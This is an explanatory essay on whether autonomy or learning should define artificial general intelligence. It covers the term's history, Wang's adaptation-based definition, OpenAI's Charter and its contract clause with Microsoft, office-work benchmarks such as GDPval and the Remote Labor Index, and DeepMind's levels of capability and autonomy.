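# Defining AGI by Autonomy or by Learning: Which Criteria Count as Evidence of General Intelligence

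## What AGI means, and two kinds of evidence for it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with general ability, rather than ability at one kind of task such as chess or translation. Researchers and companies roughly agree on this, but they disagree about how much ability a system needs, how wide a range of tasks it must cover, and what would show that it qualifies. Two kinds of evidence keep coming up in the dispute: how much a system can do on its own, and how well it learns to do what it could not do before.

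### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, feared that self-replicating factories and thinking machines would set off a new arms race. He defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and can do almost any industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. This definition already includes both sides of the present dispute, acquiring knowledge and replacing people at work. Gubrud cared more about the second, because such machines could run a mine, fly an aeroplane or plan a battle. He even counted it as an advantage that a factory could copy a finished machine, so nobody would have to school each one for twenty years.

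The term spread by another route, as the AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel didn't love the term, but he used it. He heard about Gubrud's paper only a few years later.

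None of these people fixed a threshold, and for their purposes they hardly needed one. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces the term's appeal to researchers who thought their field had shrunk to single tasks. Their example was Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, and they wanted to get back to broadly capable machines. A contrast with narrow AI was enough for that. (Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative aimed at everybody else.)

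There were also more principled reasons not to draw the line. Goertzel holds that no real system will ever be totally general, since each will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. He also holds that nobody has a totally clear idea of what intelligence is. In *What is Meant by AGI?* (2024), Xu quotes the proceedings of a 2006 workshop on AGI, according to which it was "too early" to say which conception of intelligence was correct.

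Twenty years later, the gap is harder to ignore. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), points out that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, were barely articulate, but Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that they were general and that AGI therefore arrived with them. More test scores would not settle his disagreement with Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, who says that today's far stronger models still don't qualify because a truly intelligent system would learn much more from much less reading.

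### What a system can do, and how it came to do it

Autonomy is how much a system does without human direction, correction or help. An evaluator can measure it by giving the system tasks and counting how many it finishes without intervening. OpenAI's Charter, which states the company's mission, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

Learning has to be measured differently, because a single score cannot show where a skill came from. The evaluator has to know what the system started with, or test it at least twice. The AI researcher François Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Similarly, Mitchell told Scientific American that a machine's good score on the bar exam or the SAT does not distinguish a model that repeats its training material from one that learns flexibly.

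Autonomy and learning do not always occur together. A payroll program can run unattended for years without learning anything, and a gifted apprentice who learns every day can still need constant supervision. The two may even conflict. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who thinks there is no such thing as general intelligence in machines or in people, observes in the same article that young children learn fast and flexibly but plan poorly over the long term because their minds are changing so quickly.

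Either kind of evidence can be a defining criterion or an indicator. A defining criterion is part of what AGI is, so a system that lacks it is not AGI, whatever else it can do. An indicator only makes AGI more likely, as grey hair makes it more likely that someone is old. People often mistake one for the other. The best-known case is Alan Turing's imitation game, which a machine passes if its conversation is indistinguishable from a person's. Pei Wang notes in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that Turing offered the game as a sufficient condition for thinking, not as a definition. A machine that thinks very differently from people might fail it.

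Suppose a model cannot learn anything after its release. It is not AGI if learning is a defining criterion, but if learning is an indicator, a long enough record of unaided work could outweigh the failure.

Xu takes it as an axiom that anything that cannot learn is not intelligent. He argues that a system that can adapt to an open-ended environment can learn a wide range of tasks, whereas a system that performs a wide range of tasks may only be doing what programmers told it to do. This is a good reason to treat learning as stronger evidence of intelligence than performing many tasks, but a weaker reason to make learning part of the definition. Xu calls the axiom too intuitive to need further argument, but anyone who considers a tireless but unteachable expert intelligent doesn't share that intuition. Xu also accepts the odd-sounding consequence that typical machine-learning systems are intelligent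 while developers train them and stop being intelligent when people use them.

### Four ways a model can learn

Whether that consequence holds for current models depends on what counts as learning. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to turn input into output. Training sets the weights. The developer runs the model on a vast amount of text and tasks, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats. After the developer releases the model, the weights usually stay fixed, or "frozen". Scientific American's *Building Intelligent Machines Helps Us Learn How Our Brain Works* describes Goertzel's "robot college student test", which requires putting a system through college, and nobody can do that with a model whose weights are frozen.

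A model with frozen weights can still learn from its current input, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, a model given a firm's account codes and ten invoices that a clerk has already sorted will often sort the eleventh correctly, even though nobody trained it on that firm. This learning does not carry over, because the next session starts from the same weights, without that input.

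Notes and memory files let a model carry some information from one session to the next. They depend on the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and turns to act. The harness lets the model write a line to a file, such as "this client books fuel under travel", and puts the file back into the input next time. The note lasts as long as the file does, but it helps only if the model recorded the right thing, the harness finds it again and the input has room for it. A skill that is hard to put into words will probably not carry over this way.

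The fourth way is to update the weights after release by training the model further on material from use. What the model learns this way also lasts, and the model doesn't have to look it up. This method is riskier, because new training can damage old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, and a developer cannot simply use one client's private books to train weights that every client shares. If the developer instead ships a retrained version to everybody, the product has improved, but the assistant in one office may have learned nothing from its own mistakes there.

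A system learns from use, which researchers call continual learning, when its experience on tasks after release lastingly improves its performance on later ones. Both notes and weight updates can produce this improvement. Ordinary training doesn't count because it happens before release, and in-context learning on its own doesn't count because its effects don't last beyond the context.

Whether notes should count as the *system's* learning depends on whether the system is defined as the weights alone or as the weights and the harness together. This choice can change results substantially. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) gives two scores for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test that places a system in unfamiliar environments without instructions. The model scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests.

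### Intelligence as adaptation

Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, put learning at the centre of his definition of intelligence in 1995, well before large language models. He defined a system that processes information as intelligent if it can adapt to its surroundings "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources".

Whether knowledge and resources are insufficient depends on the problem. Knowledge is sufficient when the system knows a perfect procedure for solving the problem, and resources are sufficient when it has time to run that procedure. A calculator adding two numbers has both, so even its flawless performance involves no intelligence. Wang sets three requirements for the conditions under which an intelligent system works. It is finite, with roughly fixed speed and memory that it has to allocate. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment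 and a late answer loses value. It is also open, so people may ask it or tell it anything, including things that contradict its beliefs or exceed its skills.

Wang also uses "adapt" in a narrow sense. The change must happen within a single system's lifetime and depend on that system's past experience, which rules out evolution. An attempt to adapt counts even if the future turns out unlike the past and the adjustment makes things worse. For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability". He grants that a system with fixed abilities can be the better tool in a static environment, where it is usually simpler and more efficient.

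This differs greatly from defining intelligence by capability. Let *p* be a single problem that a system meets and *a* its answer. A capability definition compares a computer with a human at matching moments, by whether the computer produces a similar *a* when given a similar *p*. Now let *P* be everything the system has experienced over its life and *A* everything it has done, so that *A* = *F*(*P*). Definitions of Wang's type compare the computer's *F* with the human's *F*. Observing a system at one moment provides evidence for the first comparison, but the second requires a record of its experiences and actions over time, because two systems that give the same answer today may respond quite differently to what happens tomorrow.

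An obvious worry about defining intelligence by adaptation is that a system could keep adapting without succeeding at anything. Crosby and Shevlin, in *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), suggest giving task success a slightly larger role, which would bring the definition closer to the way people talk about animals and human experts. Shane Legg, who had proposed the name AGI, went further. In 2007 he and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence by an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they called the addition of resource limits "either superfluous, or wrong". Wang answers that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, and that people do not usually consider trying every possibility an intelligent way to solve a problem. He seems to be right about ordinary usage on that last point, but it does not follow that success should count for as little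 as he allows.

### What a definition has to settle

Wang judges definitions by four requirements that he takes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: similarity to common usage, exactness, fruitfulness for research, and simplicity. They suit a scientist choosing a goal. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, also starts from Carnap but has a different job in mind. He wants independent evaluators to be able to agree on whether a given system has met the definition, because regulation, contracts and investment may depend on the verdict. His preprint, dated June 2026, rates a definition low, partial or high on five criteria:

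- Operationalizability: competent people could turn the definition into a test, agree on the outcome, and recognise a failure.
- Generality: breadth is built in, either through a set of domains that somebody fixed before seeing the system's results, or through required transfer to conditions the system was not prepared for.
- Explicitness on autonomy: the wording makes clear whether AGI requires autonomous goal-setting, excludes it, or admits it by degrees.
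- Reference standard: "better than a human" specifies which human, since the median adult, the well-educated adult and the expert set different bars.
- Procedural stability: the same rule gives comparable verdicts over time, and nobody moves the threshold once the results are in.

A sixth, unscored item is an audit of who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check or challenge it, and who may revise the rule.

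Aguilera Briones applied the list to five families of definition, and none rated high on all five criteria. He chose the definitions, wrote the rules and did the scoring alone, and he says independent evaluators have yet to test the method, so the ratings deserve some caution. The criteria are more useful than the ratings because anyone can check a definition against them.

This list has a separate criterion for autonomy but includes learning only under the second route to generality, transfer to unprepared conditions. The autonomy criterion penalises only vagueness, so a definition that openly accepts prompted answers can rate as high as one that demands a system with its own goals. Any argument that AGI should require autonomy or learning must therefore rest on other grounds.

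### An invented example

Two hypothetical systems keep the books for the same small firm. System A does 80% of a bookkeeper's tasks unaided on day 0 and still does 80% on day 200. System B does 40% on day 0 and improves by 0.275 percentage points a day, passing A at about day 145 and reaching 95% on day 200.

A firm that needs help for six months should choose A, which completes an average of 80% of the work over the 200 days, compared with 67.5% for B. If B then stays at 95%, its total output catches up with A's at about day 367, so a firm hiring for five years should choose B. These choices depend on how long each firm needs help and don't show which system is more general.

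A's supporters can say that it did most of the job on its first morning in an unfamiliar office, which few people could do. B's supporters can say that B learned more than half of the job after it arrived, and that A's flat line looks like the "constant and invariant ability" that Wang contrasted with intelligence. Both arguments depend on facts that the two curves don't show. If the firm's work kept changing, A may have been adapting all along to keep its performance steady. If an accountant corrected B's entries every evening, B's learning depended on help that made it less autonomous. B's improvement might also be stored in a notes file that disappears when the firm changes software.

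All of these figures also come from a single occupation. If both systems moved to stock control, A might do 80% there on the first day, or 5%. B might improve again, or it might be able to learn only bookkeeping.

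## OpenAI's definition: most economically valuable work

Under OpenAI's Charter, AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so a good record in one occupation would not be enough. The wording dates from April 2018, when it appeared in press reports such as The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), and it is still in the Charter.

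OpenAI has also used other wordings. In *The OpenAI Mission*, two of its founders, Brockman and Sutskever, wrote "automated systems" where the Charter has "highly autonomous systems". A dishwasher is automated, but few people would call it highly autonomous. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work.

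### One system, several verdicts

A system might do almost any desk task as well as a competent professional, but need a person to write the brief and check the result, and be unable to do physical work. Whether such a system is AGI under the Charter depends on how one reads each phrase of the Charter's definition.

The system works alone between the brief and the result, perhaps for days, so it is "highly autonomous" if the term means completing an assigned task alone. It fails the criterion if autonomy also includes choosing the task and noticing that the result is wrong. OpenAI does not specify how much autonomy counts as "highly" autonomous.

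*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) points out that "outperform humans" sets no reference standard. The phrase also leaves open what Aguilera Briones calls the conditions of access and effort, such as whether the human may use the same tools. Whether ties count matters too. Early in 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 beat professionals outright in 50% of comparisons on GDPval, a test of office work, and matched or beat them in 71%. The Charter's word "outperform" seems to call for the first figure, but people usually quote the second.

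Whether a system meets OpenAI's definition can depend on whether "most" is measured by jobs or by pay. Suppose an economy has 100 workers, of whom 40 do desk work for $80,000 a year and 60 do manual work for $30,000. A system that can do all of the desk work and none of the manual work covers 40% of the jobs but 64% of the pay, so it meets the definition only if "most" is measured by pay.

The last phrase, "economically valuable", seems to include manual work, since people pay for it. But Fortune (2025) paraphrased OpenAI's definition as covering "cognitive tasks", which would exclude manual work. The economic value of a task can also change. Once a machine does a task cheaply, the price of that task falls, and the work that still commands a high price is the work the machine can't do. OpenAI has not fixed a date for measuring value. If value is measured at current prices, a system could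 keep taking over tasks for years without ever reaching "most", but it would get there sooner if it were measured against the work of 2018.

The AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed a similar standard in 2005. In a passage that the Foresight Institute quotes, he suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which AI programs pass if they can perform the jobs that people ordinarily do. Progress would be measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do. This avoids some of the problems with OpenAI's definition, because machines only have to perform jobs, not outperform the people in them, and the fraction can rise without anyone deciding where AGI begins. The test also clearly includes manual work, since Nilsson's sample jobs include housekeeping cleaner as well as financial examiner and computer programmer. It still requires a decision about how to count jobs, and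 it has a difficulty of its own, because a job is more than the tasks in it.

### The definition in a contract

OpenAI also made AGI a term in its dealings with Microsoft, where a vague definition matters more than it does in a mission statement. In July 2019 it announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, followed the arrangement through the later announcements. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. According to Fortune, OpenAI alone could decide when it had achieved AGI, and Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare it too early.

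The two companies had apparently already agreed on a firmer test in 2023. The Information reported in December 2024, in a passage that Willison quotes, that under this agreement AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The figure comes from documents that OpenAI gave to investors, and it does not appear in the companies' announcements of October 2025, February 2026 or April 2026.

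Profit is easier to audit than "most work", though harder than it seems. Fletcher and Khan ask how AGI would "generate" the profit. If ordinary product income counts, the threshold mainly measures how long sales take to add up. The reported wording also referred to the *ability* to generate profits, which a balance sheet doesn't show.

OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property would last until AGI, and the companies' revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft would keep access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel's confirmation or 2030, whichever came first, but its licence for models and products now ran through 2032 and covered models built after AGI. Microsoft (2025) published the same terms.

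The panel removed the most obvious fault in the old arrangement, in which the company that stood to gain from the verdict also issued it. But the announcement did not include the experts' names or the test they would apply. In February 2026, after OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, it said jointly with Microsoft that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for applying it were unchanged, but the two companies still did not publish the definition.

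OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement on 27 April. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison takes the quoted phrase to mean that the clause no longer applies, and the technology journalist Mary Jo Foley (2026) reads it the same way in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*. They are probably right, because the exclusivity that was to last until AGI has ended and the payments now have an end date. But this is still an inference, and the announcement does not mention the research methods.

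AGI is still OpenAI's mission. In *Our principles*, published the day before the amendment, chief executive Sam Altman (2026) restated the aim of making AGI benefit everyone, this time without defining AGI.

### Two attempts to measure paid work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of office work. It comes close to quantifying the Charter's phrase, though they did not present it as a test for AGI. They chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, taking those with the largest total pay among occupations in which at least 60% of the tasks are digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote from a price list while following World Health Organization standards.

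The model gets the request and any files, and it returns a finished piece of work. Other professionals compare this with a human expert's version without being told which is which. They spend more than an hour on each comparison, but two graders still agree only 71% of the time.

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI on whole projects that freelancers had already sold. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI developed the test. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects came from 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork. Reviewers compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a "reasonable client" would accept the AI's work as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

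| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Tasks that experts devised | Projects that clients had paid for |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, design |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 2.5% (Manus) |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |
| Best score by mid-2026 | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) |

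GDPval scores rose quickly. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning, and computer use* reports 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and Mint's *ChatGPT GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Gemini 3.1 Pro* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5 a month later. OpenAI now also uses GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer assignments. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

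None of these percentages is a share of the economy. Patwardhan and colleagues left out physical work, tasks that require communication between people, and tasks that depend on proprietary software or a lot of tacit knowledge, which people pick up on the job and rarely write down. The Remote Labor Index also excludes physical labour and any work that requires talking to the client. Even a perfect score on both tests would not show that a system could do most economically valuable work.

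### Why 85% on one test and 6% on the other

GPT-5.5 took both tests, so a difference in models cannot explain the gap between its scores. The accumulation of errors in bigger projects doesn't seem to explain it either. If a project had seventeen parts and the model got each one right 84.9% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all seventeen right about 6% of the time. But longer projects would then fail more often than shorter ones, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that success rates stay flat or rise slightly as the human working time increases.

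A third test is also evidence against task length as the explanation. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares GDPval and the Remote Labor Index with APEX-Agents, a set of banking, consulting and law tasks that take people about two hours. In February 2026, the best score was 30% on these shorter tasks and 74% on GDPval's seven-hour tasks.

The kind of work seems to matter more. The Remote Labor Index needed projects whose results a reviewer could see or hear, so it includes a lot of animation, product design and architecture. Current models are weaker at this work than at writing, and weaker still at operating the professional software it requires. For one bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator and a malformed 3D model. An automated judge can miss such problems. One that the Center tested put GPT-5.5's automation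 rate at 17.9%, nearly three times the human reviewers' figure.

Models also do poorly when they have to find the relevant facts themselves. In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, which tests this with tasks set in simulated workplaces. The best model completed 12% of the work, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. The finance example involves about 2,000 files. GDPval supplies the full context in the prompt, and it reports that performance dropped when the prompt included less. Missing context can't explain the low scores on the Remote Labor Index, where the brief and files are also complete, but it is a good reason not to read 84.9% as the share of an office worker's day that GPT-5.5 could take over.

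Scores also depend on the test setup. The first models tested on the Remote Labor Index had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. The latest had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent to criticise the work before submission. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects both better models and better conditions. Better conditions alone did not raise scores much, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% with an upgraded setup.

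Brand and Burnham expect progress on such tests to come with real usefulness, but not with the replacement of whole jobs. In each test the model receives one fixed request and returns one set of files, whereas real clients change their minds partway through. If models mastered all these tests, people would probably spend more time planning, delegating and checking, which would transform office work without making the systems "highly autonomous".

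### Value, ability and use

A more basic objection is that economic value depends on what people will pay, whereas intelligence is supposed to be a cognitive property of the system itself. Fletcher and Khan note that search engines have long been better than any individual at recalling facts. Such products can earn billions, but nobody calls them AGI.

This is a very strong objection to the reported $100 billion threshold, which one popular narrow product could meet. The Charter's definition is less vulnerable because "most" work requires breadth, but it still depends on prices. Suppose manual pay doubles to $60,000 in the economy of 100 workers. The share of pay that goes to desk work falls from 64% to 47%, and the same system that had qualified as AGI no longer does.

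Supporters of an economic criterion can reply that paid work is an unusually good sample of what people need done, because it is varied and nobody designed it to make computers look capable. It is also what matters most to someone worried about wages and employment. These are good reasons to track economic value as a milestone and as an indicator of general ability, but they do not make it part of what general intelligence is.

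People also confuse capability with adoption. "Outperform" could mean that a system would do better than people if someone used it, or that it already does better in actual use. Aguilera Briones holds that economic definitions are inconclusive without evidence that AI has actually replaced labour. But replacement depends on laws, habits and costs as well as ability. Patwardhan and colleagues observe that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, so they test ability directly.

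A model that nobody is allowed to use cannot replace workers, however capable it is. For example, The Decoder reports that evaluators had tested Claude Fable 5 on only 218 of the 240 freelance projects when the US government restricted access to it. The restriction did not make the model less capable. Even where access is open, some people use AI much more than others. OpenAI describes a "capability overhang", meaning that people use less than the systems can offer, and estimates that its typical power user uses seven times as much computing power as its typical user.

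Spending is no better as a direct measure of ability. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets for AI-related freelance projects. These budgets reflect what clients want to buy, but an AI might not be able to finish any of those projects alone.

Still, employers notice things that benchmarks leave out, and if firms with cheap access to a system keep refusing to give it a job, the system may well be missing something. Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed a test that relies on employers' judgment. In his "Economic Turing Test", which Fletcher and Khan describe, an AI agent does a job without revealing that it is an AI, and passes if the employer hires it. Mann prefers the term "transformative AI" to AGI, and would use it once AI could pass the test for 50% of jobs, weighted by money.

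### Whether work already includes learning

The Charter's definition doesn't mention learning. If "work" means separate tasks, each with a complete brief, a model with frozen weights can do it. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index test this kind of work. They don't score whether doing one task helps with the next, so they can't show whether a system learns from use.

If "work" means jobs, as it did for Nilsson, learning is harder to avoid, because many jobs are impossible to keep without it. A bookkeeper who had to be told every morning how each client records fuel would soon lose the job. The tacit knowledge that GDPval excludes is largely what a worker acquires after being hired. But even on this reading, OpenAI's definition requires only performance, not learning. A system that already knew everything it would ever need to know could meet the definition, whereas Wang would deny that such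 a system was intelligent at all.

The phrase "highly autonomous" may make learning more directly relevant. If a system forgets corrections, someone has to repeat them, and the more often that happens, the less autonomous the system is. How much this counts against a system depends on how often its work changes and whether saving corrections in a notes file is enough.

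## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI: autonomy rated apart from capability

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades a system by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. OpenAI's Charter includes autonomy in its definition of AGI, but this paper rates autonomy on a separate scale.

### Levels instead of a threshold

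Level 0 means no AI at all. Above it are five levels of performance:

- Level 1, Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person.
- Level 2, Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- Level 3, Expert: at least the 90th percentile.
- Level 4, Exceptional (originally called Virtuoso): at least the 99th percentile.
- Level 5, Superhuman: better than everyone.

"Skilled adults" are adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, is a narrow system at Level 5, "Superhuman". A general system at that level would be a superintelligence. Morris and colleagues placed the chatbots of 2023 at the lowest general level, "Emerging AGI", and *Characterizing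 AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) still described the higher general levels as not yet achieved.

Under this scheme, nobody can answer "Is it AGI?" without choosing a level. The scheme is much more precise about performance than about generality, which has only two values, narrow and general. Morris and colleagues do not list the tasks that a general system must master or say what share of them it must pass. They expect the share to be very high but below 100%, since no person can do everything either. They also want a "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding tasks. This would make it harder to train a system specifically for the test, but two systems assessed a year apart would take different tests, which is a problem for the procedural stability that Aguilera Briones asks for.

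### The six principles

Morris and colleagues based the levels on six principles, which they drew from a review of nine earlier definitions. Two of these principles explain the scheme's shape, because they require a definition to cover both generality and performance and to describe the path to AGI instead of a single endpoint. A third limits the tasks to cognitive and metacognitive ones (metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking), so a system doesn't need a body. A fourth, ecological validity, means that tests should resemble what people do in real life.

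The other two principles matter most for the dispute about autonomy and learning. "Capabilities, not processes" means a system qualifies by what it can do, so it doesn't have to think like a person or be conscious. "Potential, not deployment" means a system qualifies if it could do the work, even if nobody uses it or the law forbids its use.

A system's potential and its everyday performance can differ. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert in theory, because it produced better pictures than most people can draw. They thought it might only be Competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts needed to get its best images.

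### The autonomy scale

Autonomy has six levels of its own, which describe how a person and an AI system divide the work. For each level, Morris and colleagues predicted how capable a system would probably have to be.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | Probably needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | The person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | Nothing |
| 1. Tool | The person controls the task, and AI does routine parts | Checking grammar | Competent narrow AI |
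| 2. Consultant | AI does substantial work, but only when asked | Summarising documents | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
| 3. Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4. Expert | AI leads, and the person guides it or does subtasks | Using AI to advance science | Expert AGI |
| 5. Agent | AI is fully autonomous | An independent personal assistant | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

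"Levels of AGI" treats the two scales as correlated, but says capability "unlocks" autonomy without determining it. Even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, learners and driving examiners will still need cars that a person drives. Similarly, a company could build an AGI and only let it answer questions.

If the definition of AGI depended on what a system is permitted to do, a company could make its AGI no longer count as AGI by changing a setting, even though the system's abilities would be the same. This is a strong reason to keep permission out of the definition.

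Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, make the same case with a thought experiment. They keep the model, tools, computer and user's request constant. The user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the lowest of their five levels, the user plans the research while the agent suggests search terms and completes lines of code. At the third, the agent plans and carries out the research, consulting the user along the way. At the highest, the user only watches. A weak system can also have a lot of autonomy. For example, an agent that can only call a calculator might run in the background all day without supervision.

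Usage data also suggest that ability alone does not set autonomy. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how long Claude Code, the company's programming agent, works in each turn before it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was smooth, whereas better models alone should have produced a jump at each release. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with 750 sessions.

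Anthropic concludes that its models can handle more autonomy than they exercise. Turn length is a rough measure, though, because a better model may finish the same job sooner, and the product and its users were also changing. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January.

### Planning and recovery as abilities

Giving a system permission to work alone does not make it able to do so. Suppose a firm removes every restriction from a weak agent and asks it to organise a conference. The agent books a hall, forgets the date, doesn't notice that the hotel booking clashes with it, and stops. Finishing the task requires the ability to plan, keep track of a goal over many steps, and notice and repair mistakes, and removing restrictions does not give the agent those abilities.

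DeepMind's later work supports this objection. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) counts planning, maintaining goals, and monitoring and correcting errors among the abilities to expect of a generally intelligent system. It also quotes the book for which Legg, a co-author of both DeepMind papers, suggested the name AGI. That book included "autonomous self-control" in its description of AGI. Even the 2023 paper partly supports the objection, since it says that the three highest levels of autonomy may work well only if the system has skills such as knowing when to ask for help.

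*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, separates two meanings of autonomy by giving every agent two ratings from 1 to 5, one for what it can do and one for what the company allows. An agent with a capability rating of 3 can complete tasks that people define. At 4 it can plan how to reach a goal, and at 5 it can also monitor and adapt a whole operation. An agent's permission rating must not exceed its capability rating, but the company can set it as far below as the risk requires. For example, an agent can undo mistakes in code it commits to a repository, but may not be able to undo commands it sends to a chemical plant. Companies already treat employees this way, since someone who could negotiate a contract alone may still need a signature.

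DeepMind's argument therefore justifies leaving permission to work alone out of the definition, but not leaving out the capacity to do so. The principle of potential over deployment favours including that capacity, because systems are judged by what they could do if allowed. The Charter's "highly autonomous" is also defensible if it refers to the capacity. The 2023 framework can count this capacity as part of performance, but only if the benchmark contains tasks long and messy enough to require it.

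Permission and ability aren't entirely separate. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that agents will become better at learning and inference because they can choose their own actions, including which data to learn from, how long to learn, and when to use outside software or memory. If he is right, restricting a system's autonomy also makes it less capable, so an evaluator who wants to know its potential has to lift the restrictions during the test.

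An agent's capacity for autonomy is harder to measure than how rarely a person steps in. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its most common reason for stopping, in 35% of cases, is to offer the user a choice between approaches. Counting the minutes an agent works unaided would penalise this behaviour, but Morris and colleagues treat knowing when to ask for help as an ability that an AGI benchmark should test. Anthropic admits that some of the questions may be unnecessary. A useful test would have to distinguish an agent that asks because only the user can decide from one that asks because it is stuck.

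### Where learning comes in

The 2023 framework includes learning, but not autonomy, in its definition of generality. Morris and colleagues list the ability to learn new skills as a metacognitive task, along with knowing when to ask for help and understanding other people's minds. They call the ability to learn "essential to generality" because developers cannot prepare a system in advance for every possible use.

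Although learning is a process, testing for it is consistent with the principle of ignoring processes, because an evaluator can do it without looking inside the system. She can invent a card game, see how well the system plays, teach it the game and see whether it improves. She doesn't need to know whether the system changed its weights or wrote itself a note, so in this sense learning is one more capability.

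Morris and colleagues' reason for requiring learning fits awkwardly with their first principle. If learning matters because nobody can prepare a system for everything, then it is a means to breadth. If a developer somehow did prepare a system for everything, including every task that testers would later add, denying that it was AGI because it had not learned its skills would mean judging it by its history, which the first principle rules out. By this reasoning, learning is only an indicator, though a very strong one, since no developer could really do this.

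The same paper contains a better argument, that to show a system is not AGI at a given level, a tester only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Picking up an unfamiliar game is such a task, so a system that can't do it has a gap in its abilities, just as it would if it couldn't do arithmetic. This makes learning part of the definition without appealing to processes, but only as one requirement among many, whereas for Wang intelligence consists of learning.

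The 2023 framework doesn't specify how long the new skill has to last, so in-context learning seems to count.

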